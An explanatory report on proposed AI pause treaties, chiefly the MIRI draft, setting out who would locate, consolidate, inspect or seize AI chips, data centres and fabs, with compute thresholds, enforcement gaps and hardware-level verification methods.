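# Who would take control of AI chips, data centres and fabs under a pause treaty

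## What would a pause treaty have to bring under control, and who controls it today?

A pause treaty is an agreement between states to stop or cap the development of more capable AI systems until agreed conditions hold. No such treaty exists, although researchers have published drafts. Companies train AI systems on specialised chips housed in data centres, and a small number of factories make those chips. To stop the training, someone would need authority over the chips, data centres and factories, most of which belong to private firms in a handful of countries.

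### Why a halt to training leads to hardware

A company makes a new AI model through training, in which computers work through a very large body of text, images or practice tasks and adjust billions of numbers inside the model to improve its output. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of calculations. Frontier training means the largest runs, which produce the most capable models.

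An AI chip is a processor built mainly for training or running such models. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The H100 went on sale in 2022 and performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

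A training run lasts C / (N × r × u) seconds, where C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, r the speed of one chip in operations per second and u the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. Under California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, a model counts as a frontier model if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size takes about 29 days on 100,000 H100s at 40% of full speed, and about 500 years on 16 H100s. This gap is why people who draft pause treaties look to hardware first.

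The chips are also expensive and hard to conceal in bulk. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips at $10,000 each, or $250 million for the chips alone, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a 2025 guide to the chip supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI. Nvidia's newer H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the largest sites now draw hundreds of megawatts each. Satellites can detect the buildings and their waste heat, and grid operators can see the load. PauseAI concedes that an underground site, or one beside other heavy industry, could evade both methods. A hundred chips, however, fit in a few racks and give off no signal that a satellite would detect.

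Each AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit in the same package as the processor and supply it with data. With ordinary memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. A data centre houses the servers, along with the power supply, the cooling and the fast network that lets thousands of chips work on a single run. A fab is a factory that makes chips by printing circuits on silicon discs called wafers. Printing the most advanced chips requires an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which projects light of a very short wavelength onto the wafer. One of these machines costs about $200 million, and a modern fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion.

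A treaty would have to cover both the chips already in use and the supply of new ones. Existing data centres could all continue training if the treaty only closed the fabs. If it covered only data centres, the fabs would keep producing chips, some of which could end up at undeclared sites.

In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir disputes how much leverage hardware gives governments, because AI also needs data, algorithms and talent, all of which are spread across the world economy. "You cannot inspect a model the way you inspect a reactor," he writes. He is right about the model, which is a file that anyone can copy. But inspectors can visit a data centre, and a frontier training run needs one as well as data, algorithms and talent.

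More efficient software is a more serious difficulty. PauseAI cites ALBERT, a language model that outperformed its predecessor BERT with one-eighteenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If a new method cuts the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of ten, a chip limit that was just strict enough last year is now ten times too loose. Hardware controls would therefore work only for a time, unless the parties tightened the limits as methods improved or also restricted research into new methods.

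### From declaration to destruction

States can bring hardware under control by milder or harsher means. The mildest is declaration, which requires owners to report how many chips they hold, of what type, and where. Monitoring checks those reports through inspectors, power meters or software on the chips. A restriction on use allows the chips to run only for permitted work, such as serving existing models. Harsher still, a state can order the owners to switch the chips off and verify that they stay off.

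A state can also make owners move scattered chips into a limited number of declared, monitored facilities, which is called consolidation. The MIRI draft, a model agreement that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, would require any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in such a facility. Owners can still hold title to the chips they move and use them over a network, much as cloud customers already use chips remotely.

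Taking possession goes further, because the state's own people then physically control the property. It is seizure if the owner does not consent, whether or not title passes, and requisition if a statute allows the government to use or buy the property compulsorily, usually for compensation. The remaining options are conversion, which changes what the hardware or plant is used for (a fab might switch from AI chips to chips for cars), and, as a last resort, destruction.

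Each harsher step mainly gives a state more time before an operator who abandons the treaty can run AI chips again. Arms controllers call this interval the breakout time. An operator can switch idle chips back on within days. If the chips no longer exist, a fab has to make new ones, and if the fab has lost its machines, the wait runs to years. The harsher steps also cost more and intrude further on private property, so they need firmer legal authority.

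Few of these measures require a change of owner. According to Amir, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, and the company could comply only by disabling them for every customer. The department decided whether the models ran, but Anthropic still owned them and kept its staff. A government could give a similar order about the chips that run the models, if its law allowed it.

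### Who owns and runs the hardware

Private companies own most of the world's AI chips. The American cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, run large data centres and rent out computing power. Meta and xAI use their data centres mainly for their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use. In China, the big operators include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei. Because AI laboratories often train their models on rented chips, a treaty that applied only to the laboratories would miss many of the companies that can shut those chips down.

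Nvidia designs most of the chips but owns no fab, and it has no physical control over a chip once it has sold it. PauseAI wants to make chips controllable after sale through firmware (the low-level software built into a device) that would require users to obtain a licence to run a chip beyond a set number of cycles. The group thinks this could be done within a year. Whoever issued the licences would then control chips that belonged to someone else.

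Far fewer companies operate further up the supply chain. According to PauseAI's figures from about 2025, which are only a rough guide to the present, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made roughly 90% of modern AI chips. Three firms dominated the best high-bandwidth memory, with SK Hynix in the lead. ASML, in the Netherlands, was the only maker of EUV machines.

| What they supply | Main companies | Where the companies have their seat |
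|---|---|---|
| Data centres and the chips in them | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Meta, xAI; Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Huawei | United States; China |
| Chip designs | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei | United States; China |
| Finished chips (fabs) | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE | Taiwan |
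| EUV machines and their optics | ASML; Zeiss | Netherlands; Germany |
| Wafers and photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo; Siltronic; DuPont | Japan; Germany; United States |

A state can claim authority on grounds other than where a company is headquartered. The simplest is territory, because a government can send officials to any building within its borders, whoever owns it. The United States has the largest share of the world's AI computing power on its soil and China the second largest, so these two could reach most of it directly. It is harder to tell how much lies outside their reach, because no public register shows where the chips are. Mapping their locations is among the first things PauseAI asks governments to do. TSMC's main fabs are in Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, and that alone would complicate Taiwan's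 place in any treaty.

States also claim authority over exported goods that contain their technology. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. The Dutch government requires permits to export EUV machines. PauseAI notes that ASML can also disable its machines remotely, a feature meant mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded.

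A country can respond to export controls by building what it can no longer buy. Amir points out that within a year of tighter American controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, and PauseAI reports that its advanced production suffered from low yields, meaning many of the chips were defective. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that the Chinese had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that Washington lets them buy, because they were trying to build their own supply chain. He thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), though he has an interest in saying so. Even if he is right, Beijing controls SMIC's fabs, and no combination of American, Dutch and Taiwanese controls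 could close them, so a treaty would need China's consent to cover those plants.

### The political position in December 2026

Calls to slow AI development grew during 2026, and several came from AI companies. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slower pace in three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, above all with China. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* stresses that he did not ask for a halt. He preferred checkpoints, where a model that reached a given capability level would need evidence of its safety before it could advance. He also said that agreements with authoritarian governments must address the risk of secret non-compliance, a problem that a treaty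 on hardware would also face. The White House then reached a voluntary accord with leading AI companies.

The companies have since voluntarily gone somewhat further. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research to improve its successors. The same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* notes that there is no agreed measure for such limits, and that governments would have to decide how to enforce them and whether they apply across borders. A company that delays a run keeps its chips and can reverse the decision at any time.

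In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. President Trump's position is less settled. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, he afterwards told a Fox News correspondent that he and China's leader, Xi Jinping, both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if the rules destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

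In September the US and Chinese governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. The statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) promise an exchange of views but not limits on development. By mid-November neither side had explained publicly who would staff the line or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that a human should take part in any military decision that AI makes, but according to VOA, no written statement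 from the summit contains that agreement.

Custody of chips is not part of any of this. Neither Trump's opening remarks in Shenzhen nor the Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI chips, though the new export rule took effect that day and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. Amir argues that a pause fails because of this distrust, since Washington would not accept a freeze unless it could confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and Beijing would not stop while American firms were ahead. Control of hardware might address Washington's worry, because inspectors can count chips and check whether they are running, but it does not address Beijing's.

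The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng are in charge of the dialogue and also handle the two countries' trade talks, and their staffs prepared the round through the channels used for those talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with the tariff truce still unsettled.

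## Whom do the draft treaties put in charge?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, would put national governments in charge of the chips on their own soil. The United States and China would jointly run the treaty, and an international staff would keep the records and coordinate inspections. Companies could keep ownership of their hardware if they housed it in a declared building and let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise, and they concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

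### Two governments at the top

Article III creates an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of the international staff. It also approves challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site where a party suspects a violation. The Council can act only if every member consents. The Technical Body, led by a Director-General, handles declarations, monitoring and technical standards, and any Council member can veto its decisions. In an emergency the Director-General can immediately change a training threshold or the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

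Other states that join get no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, and any party may suggest an amendment, but amendments bind everyone as soon as the Council members agree on them. The United States and China could rewrite the duties of the Netherlands, home of the only maker of EUV machines, without a Dutch vote. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that no AI treaty can work without these two powers and that a small Council can respond quickly. They leave room for more members and expect states with leverage over AI to bargain for a seat. But MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* describes the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China alone.

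Taiwan is the most awkward case, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and China would hold a veto in the Council. The commentary to the MIRI draft cites a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the 1970 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way agreement that includes the United States. A similar arrangement could admit chip inspectors to TSMC's fabs, but it would not settle who decides how much those fabs may produce. The Council may cap annual production of AI chips, so China would gain a say over TSMC's output while Taiwan had none.

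The veto also limits what the Council can do about its own members. Article III does not require a member to stand aside when its own conduct is in question, so the United States could block a challenge inspection on American soil, and China could block one on Chinese soil. MIRI suggests that the Council could act as a neutral arbitrator in disputes, which is plausible for a dispute between India and Brazil, but hardly for one between the Council's two members.

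The United States and China would have much more control over each other at declared sites. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and either could refuse. This rule would apply in every member state, so a Chinese inspector could stop a run in Texas and an American inspector could stop one in Shanghai or Paris. Both governments would also receive everything the Coalition Technical Body collects, unfiltered. The veto therefore matters mainly for undeclared sites, where each government would depend on its own intelligence services to find what the other had hidden.

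### Each state rounds up its own chips

Article V leaves the physical work to national governments. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find and list every covered chip cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility the state has declared to the Coalition Technical Body. The list must give the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. After that, moving AI chips requires 14 days' notice and the Body's approval, except in emergencies. Broken chips count as working ones until the Body certifies their destruction.

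A government has powers at home that foreign inspectors lack. It can make reporting compulsory, demand several years of sales records from Nvidia, Dell and other suppliers, question the technicians who build data centres, and send the police. Inspectors from the other parties would accompany the domestic authorities, watch the transfers and compare the inventories with their own countries' intelligence. The Coalition Technical Body would coordinate these visits and keep the register, but the domestic authorities would run the search.

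Consolidation in this form does not require nationalisation. Scher and colleagues would let data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay in place and in private hands, provided the owners could fit them with adequate security and monitoring equipment. Owners of clusters below 1,000 would have to send their chips to a larger site. The plan gives no rule for clusters between those sizes. Governments might also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them voluntarily. None of the fifteen articles requires a government to pay, but the commentary mentions that the United States might use eminent domain, the power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

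The 120-day deadline in Article V conflicts with the timetable in the same document. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. A state that kept to this timetable would be in breach of Article V from day 121. This would do little practical damage because most AI chips are in a few large facilities, but if nearly every party breaks the rule at the start, each can accuse the others of a violation.

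A second gap is that no article obliges a state to punish a company that hides chips, although Article IX obliges each state to punish people who carry out forbidden research. Each state has to "ensure" that the clusters end up in declared facilities, but it decides for itself how to compel a reluctant owner. A state with weak penalties, or none, could satisfy the wording of the treaty until someone found the hidden chips.

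The arrangement also relies on each government to search for chips that it may want to hide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say domestic consolidation may not be enough on its own. They estimate, for example, that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The owners would have to declare chips they got in breach of American export rules, and the articles offer them no amnesty. The Chinese government would have to give the US government a list showing how far those rules had failed.

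### Why the limit is sixteen chips

How hard the search is depends on the size of the clusters a state must find. The MIRI draft covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold equal to about $500,000 worth of chips at 2025 prices. MIRI compares a cluster of 16 to that of a well-funded university laboratory. Two standard servers with eight H100s each are outside the rule, but adding a third in the same building brings them under it. A single rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceeds the threshold.

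Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit the treaty's training thresholds. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are forbidden and runs above 10²² FLOP need approval, so an unmonitored cluster has to be too slow to reach the forbidden size in a reasonable time. A chip performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, which gives an H100 a speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵. Sixteen of them at 50% utilisation reach

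16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that speed 10²² operations take about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ take a hundred times as long, which is two years. The same calculation for larger clusters shows how quickly the margin disappears:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
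| 100 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

Someone with 16 undeclared chips could pass the lower threshold in a week without permission, which Scher and colleagues accept as a tolerable risk. Reaching the forbidden size with those chips would take two years, which they think is impractical enough to deter most people.

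Article IV also forbids more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training, meaning further training of a finished model, and it counts any training of a model from before the treaty as post-training. Many of these older models are freely available on the internet. As the middle column shows, 16 chips that no one has to declare could break this rule in 73 days rather than two years. Ten sets of 16 chips in ten different buildings could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time if the owner could make them work together efficiently. This would be illegal, because the draft treats chips that share a workload as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to notice ten small rooms instead of one data centre.

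Better training methods would weaken this limit too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the limit would have to drop from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after the next. The authorities would then be looking for hardware that many individuals could afford, which is the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts research.

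Lower limits also make the search harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. For the smallest clusters, they rate sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners as very useful to domestic authorities, and give satellites no role. A foreign state can photograph a large data centre from orbit but can't easily run a sting operation inside another country, so the treaty would depend more on the host government as clusters got smaller.

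### When a state has to give up its hardware

The MIRI draft obliges a state to give up its own hardware in two situations. One, covered by Article XI, is when a state stays in the treaty but breaks it. Another party first raises its concern with the suspected state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. If the concern remains unresolved, the Executive Council can take it up. If the Council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, call for sanctions, require the state to give up AI hardware or recommend Protective Actions. Protective Actions are a separate measure under Article XII, which lets other states seize or destroy chips as a last resort.

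Article XI does not specify who would receive the hardware, and the Council has no officers who could collect it. The violating state would have to carry out the order itself, and the companies that bore the loss might have broken no rule. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block an order against itself, so in practice Article XI would bind only other states.

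Under Article XV, a party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a formula common in arms control treaties. During those months it must move all covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory and into control approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The Coalition Technical Body and the Council members would oversee the process. Afterwards the state may not rebuild, because Article I allows only parties to operate potentially dangerous AI hardware.

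Scher and colleagues admit that these duties exceed anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice. The duties also cover far more than AI chip production, because the draft classes every chip made on a 28-nanometre process or finer as advanced, while most AI chips come from much finer 5-nanometre processes. If South Korea withdrew, it would have to surrender or disable machines that make ordinary phone processors as well as those that make AI chips. For private owners, monitoring would then become expropriation, again without any clause on compensation.

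It is doubtful that a large power would comply. The United States and China hold most of the chips, so the duty would fall most heavily on them, and nobody can easily compel either state. Article XV does not suspend a departing Council member's veto during the year of notice, so that member could block every proposal for the custody of its own chips. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

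The draft treaties mention some stronger measures without adopting them. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that let either side permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several governments renew a licence. States could also place important hardware in third countries, where others could confiscate it after a withdrawal. Each measure would shift some control while both sides still wanted the treaty, so it would not rely on the goodwill of a government that had already decided to withdraw.

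### The earlier version and its stronger agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves much more to an international body. The drafters say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The thresholds, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the 120-day deadline and each state's duty to gather its own chips are the same as in the later text, but the institutions are very different.

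The earlier version sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with its own inspectors. The agency monitors the consolidation, verifies what the chips are doing and carries out challenge inspections. In the later version the parties do this work themselves and the Coalition Technical Body coordinates it. Each member state has one vote in a conference, which elects ten of the fifteen members of the Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other seats. No one has a veto, so eight votes in a full Council could send inspectors to a site in Nevada or Xinjiang even if the US or Chinese government objected. That government could still reject individual members of the inspection team.

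The two texts also differ on who sees the details of declared training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It*, the agency keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation. Under the MIRI draft, the US and Chinese governments see everything. A French or Japanese company would probably prefer the arrangement in *If Anyone Builds It*, since it would not have to show its training code to the governments of its largest competitors.

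The MIRI draft is stricter than the earlier text about medium-sized training runs. It does not allow a run to start until the American and Chinese inspectors have both agreed in writing. Under the earlier text, a run counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency may extend that period.

Scher and colleagues justify the later design by pointing to low trust between the United States and China. They expect each to insist on checking the other with its own people, and they want to centralise only what cannot work otherwise. This makes the treaty easier for the two governments that matter most to sign, but no vote could enforce it against them. The earlier version's majority rule could in theory bind a great power, but that version would be harder to sign, because the United States and China would have to accept in advance that eight other governments could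 open their data centres. The permanent members of the Security Council have not accepted majority rule over their own security there, and each has a veto.

Both texts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country and require the host to grant access within 24 hours. With a threshold of 16 chips, a large country could contain thousands of buildings that might house a forbidden cluster. Twenty visits could test a few well-founded suspicions, but the host's own authorities would still have to do most of the checking.

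MIRI has kept the later design, and its May 2026 summary describes the same institutions and thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of their paper under the same title on 15 July, in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. This version has the same two-member Council and 16-chip limit, and refers readers to the longer paper for the treaty's articles.

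### Other proposals

A few years earlier, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on developing AI systems with more than a set amount of computation. The MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is a similar cap. Such a cap regulates AI development, but someone still has to find out who has enough chips to exceed it.

*New AI safety treaty paper out*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a review of treaty proposals that recommends a more permissive arrangement, the conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could exceed a compute threshold if they accepted rigorous oversight. Auditors would examine their models, information security and corporate governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development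 if it judged the risks unacceptable. This power applies to the developer's work, so a company ordered to pause would stop training but could keep its data centre, much like Anthropic when it withdrew its models in June 2026.

PauseAI would enforce its pause by tracking GPUs. The group reasons that few actors can secretly train even a model the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, because doing so costs millions of dollars. This argument, like the 16-chip limit, weakens as training becomes cheaper.

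*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. A 2025 proposal by Miotti and colleagues, apparently *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI, relies mainly on permission. Authorities would license developers, approve training runs in advance and keep a register of chip locations. Companies that rent out computing power would check their customers' identities, and authorities could shut chips down through built-in switches. A white paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues from the same year focuses on supply. It would restrict exports of chips and fab equipment, cap production, track new chips and license their use through firmware, with inspectors on site. Neither proposal would gather existing chips into monitored facilities.

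Of the eight drafts, only MIRI's would require owners to consolidate their chips. The others leave the chips where they are and try to control them through inspections, licences or the hardware itself. Scher and colleagues consider that unworkable for now, because they believe current chips are too insecure for remote control. They expect it to take two to five years of development before inspectors could trust such mechanisms against a capable state. If they are right, the proposals without consolidation must either wait for better chips or accept weaker assurance in the meantime. If engineers succeed sooner, the costliest part of the MIRI draft's Article V may become unnecessary, and owners could keep even small clusters on their own premises.

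### Where enforcement breaks first

Koopmanschap and Barten started from the principle that any computing power sufficient to violate an agreement must be under control. They divided the authorities' task into three parts: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, keeping new chips from reaching unmonitored places, and finding existing chips outside the system. They recorded which measures each of the eight proposals contained, then asked at what cluster size each kind of measure would stop working. They called this size the enforcement breaking point.

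*Is a pause enforceable*, a forum post about the paper, takes a position between people who think a pause needs only political will and people who think no one can stop technical progress. A government might be able to catch every relevant GPU as long as dangerous training runs need many of them.

The proposals overlap a good deal, and most of their ideas concern facilities that inspectors already know about. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where chips are, but only two would cap production. Six would use satellites to look for undeclared sites. The white paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues and a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre include none of the eight detection methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list, so neither covers who would find hidden chips.

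Detection is also the first part of enforcement to fail as clusters get smaller. If a known facility breaks the rules, someone can cut its power. New chips pass through so few factories that the authorities could track them or, at worst, halt production. Hidden chips have no such bottleneck. Satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI threshold is more than 600 times lower than that.

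The research group Epoch AI used public records and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could name the companies that own 15.7 million of the 20.2 million. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China, without naming a company, and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller firms and unknown owners. Epoch looked only for large sites and had no power to demand documents, so a government with access to sales records should do much better. But if even one chip in a thousand escaped a government's search, about 20,000 would remain outside the system. If someone assembled them in one place, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in well under a day.

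Koopmanschap and Barten's more optimistic findings are less well supported. They follow Scher and colleagues in treating the regime inside monitored facilities as technically sufficient, without testing it. Their tables record whether a proposal mentions a measure, not how well the measure would work. They also set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles. Halting production at every fab may be technically simple because there are few fabs, but the plan could still fail if Taipei or Beijing refuses.

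One result bears directly on who should be in charge. If the parties controlled all new chips from the first day, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. That single search would then matter more than any later inspection, and both versions of the MIRI text entrust it to the national authorities. The table compares these two texts, with silence meaning that none of the fifteen articles assigns the task:

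| Task | MIRI draft (November 2025) | Earlier web version |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Each state on its own territory; other parties check with inspectors and intelligence | Each state on its own territory; the International Superintelligence Agency checks |
| Take control of them | Each state moves them into declared facilities; owners may keep title | Each state moves them into declared facilities; no article requires a change of owner |
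| Pay the owners | Silent | Silent |
| Verify how owners use them | Inspectors from the parties, above all the United States and China; the Coalition Technical Body coordinates | The agency's own inspectors |
| Order a violating state to give up hardware | Executive Council, by consensus of the United States and China | Executive Council, by majority of 15 members |
| Receive a violator's hardware | Silent | Silent |
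| Receive a departing state's hardware | Whoever the Executive Council approves, unless the state disables it | Whoever the agency approves, unless the state disables it |
| Punish a company that hides chips | Silent | Silent |
| Punish a state | The Council may call for sanctions; individual states may take Protective Actions | The Council may call for sanctions; individual states may take Protective Actions |

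## What would be done to the chips, data centres and fabs, step by step?

Under the MIRI draft, most large data centres would keep running, but only for permitted work such as serving existing models, and with foreign inspectors on site. Owners would need permission to move, sell or scrap a chip. Fabs could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each chip from the wafer to the data centre. This plan leaves most of the hardware intact, so a state that expelled the inspectors could start a forbidden training run within hours.

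### Converting a large data centre

Scher and colleagues propose that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents come under control on the first day. National officials and inspectors from other parties would go in immediately to stop anyone from removing chips, while aircraft monitored the site from above. The operator would hand over a list of the chips and the connections between them. The site could stay where it is if the owner could secure it, because it is above the 10,000 mark.

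A cluster of 5,000 is too small for that rule and too large for the one that moves clusters of fewer than 1,000. Article V lets the Coalition Technical Body tell a state to use fewer locations, so the Body would probably decide such cases one at a time. Until then, the owner would not know whether a retrofit was worth paying for.

The retrofit consists of tamper-proof cameras, stronger physical security, and meters for power, heat and network traffic. The operator should also move ordinary servers out of the building where possible, because mixed equipment makes the measurements harder to interpret. Scher and colleagues concede that moving the servers may cause more trouble than it saves. Companies that saw the treaty coming could install the equipment early, so that inspectors would only have to check it.

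Article VII then requires continuous on-site verification. It doesn't specify the number of inspectors, but the commentary cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Two people cannot watch 100,000 chips, so inspectors would have to rely mostly on instruments and records.

Inspectors mainly have to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model to answer users). Samar Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the engineering literature on 20 possible controls and found a weakness in each of the simple measurements. Power meters show that a site is working hard, but climate simulations also draw heavy, steady power, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms. Software that combines power, network and chip data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across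 ten types of model, but only with cooperative operators. No one has systematically tested it on an operator who disguises the work.

Inspectors could also use the traffic in and out of a data centre as evidence of how the operator used its computing power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording this traffic at the uplink, which connects the data centre's clusters to the outside world. One measuring point then covers a whole cluster, and the inspectors need no access to individual chips. They would still have to compare the raw records with the operator's declarations.

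Article VII also lets inspectors test those declarations. The operator states what a group of chips did during a period, and the inspectors repeat a sample of that work and compare the results. If the operator declared inference but ran training, the results should not match. The sample has to be random, and the operator must be unable to alter the records afterwards.

### Limits that make training slow

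Inspectors could also make the chips bad at training, rather than only monitor them, by slowing the links between them. Chips that train a model together repeatedly exchange their updates to it. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one full exchange involves about 200 gigabytes. A link that carries 50 gigabytes a second moves this in four seconds, but a link that carries one gigabyte a second needs more than three minutes, during which the chips may sit idle. Answering users' questions with a trained model requires much less traffic between groups of chips, so a site with slow links could still do it.

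This method is attractive because an operator who wanted to train again would have to rewire the building in front of the cameras. But its effectiveness depends on how models are trained, which is already changing. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before sharing its results, so a slow link delays training less. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, so slow cables would probably still hinder a frontier run, but how much is uncertain. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of the bandwidth at which frontier training becomes impractical while legitimate work can continue.

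Scher and colleagues would address part of this problem by restricting research into distributed training. The treaty would then depend on controlling what researchers learn and publish as well as the cables.

The draft's other two limits are cruder. Inspectors could cap a chip's speed, but this would slow permitted inference along with forbidden training. They could also restrict numerical precision, which helps to separate AI from other work because AI models run well on 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, while many scientific simulations need 64-bit ones. If a site claims to forecast the weather, inspectors could confine its chips to 64-bit arithmetic, at which they are much slower. This does little for a site that serves AI models, since training and inference can use the same formats.

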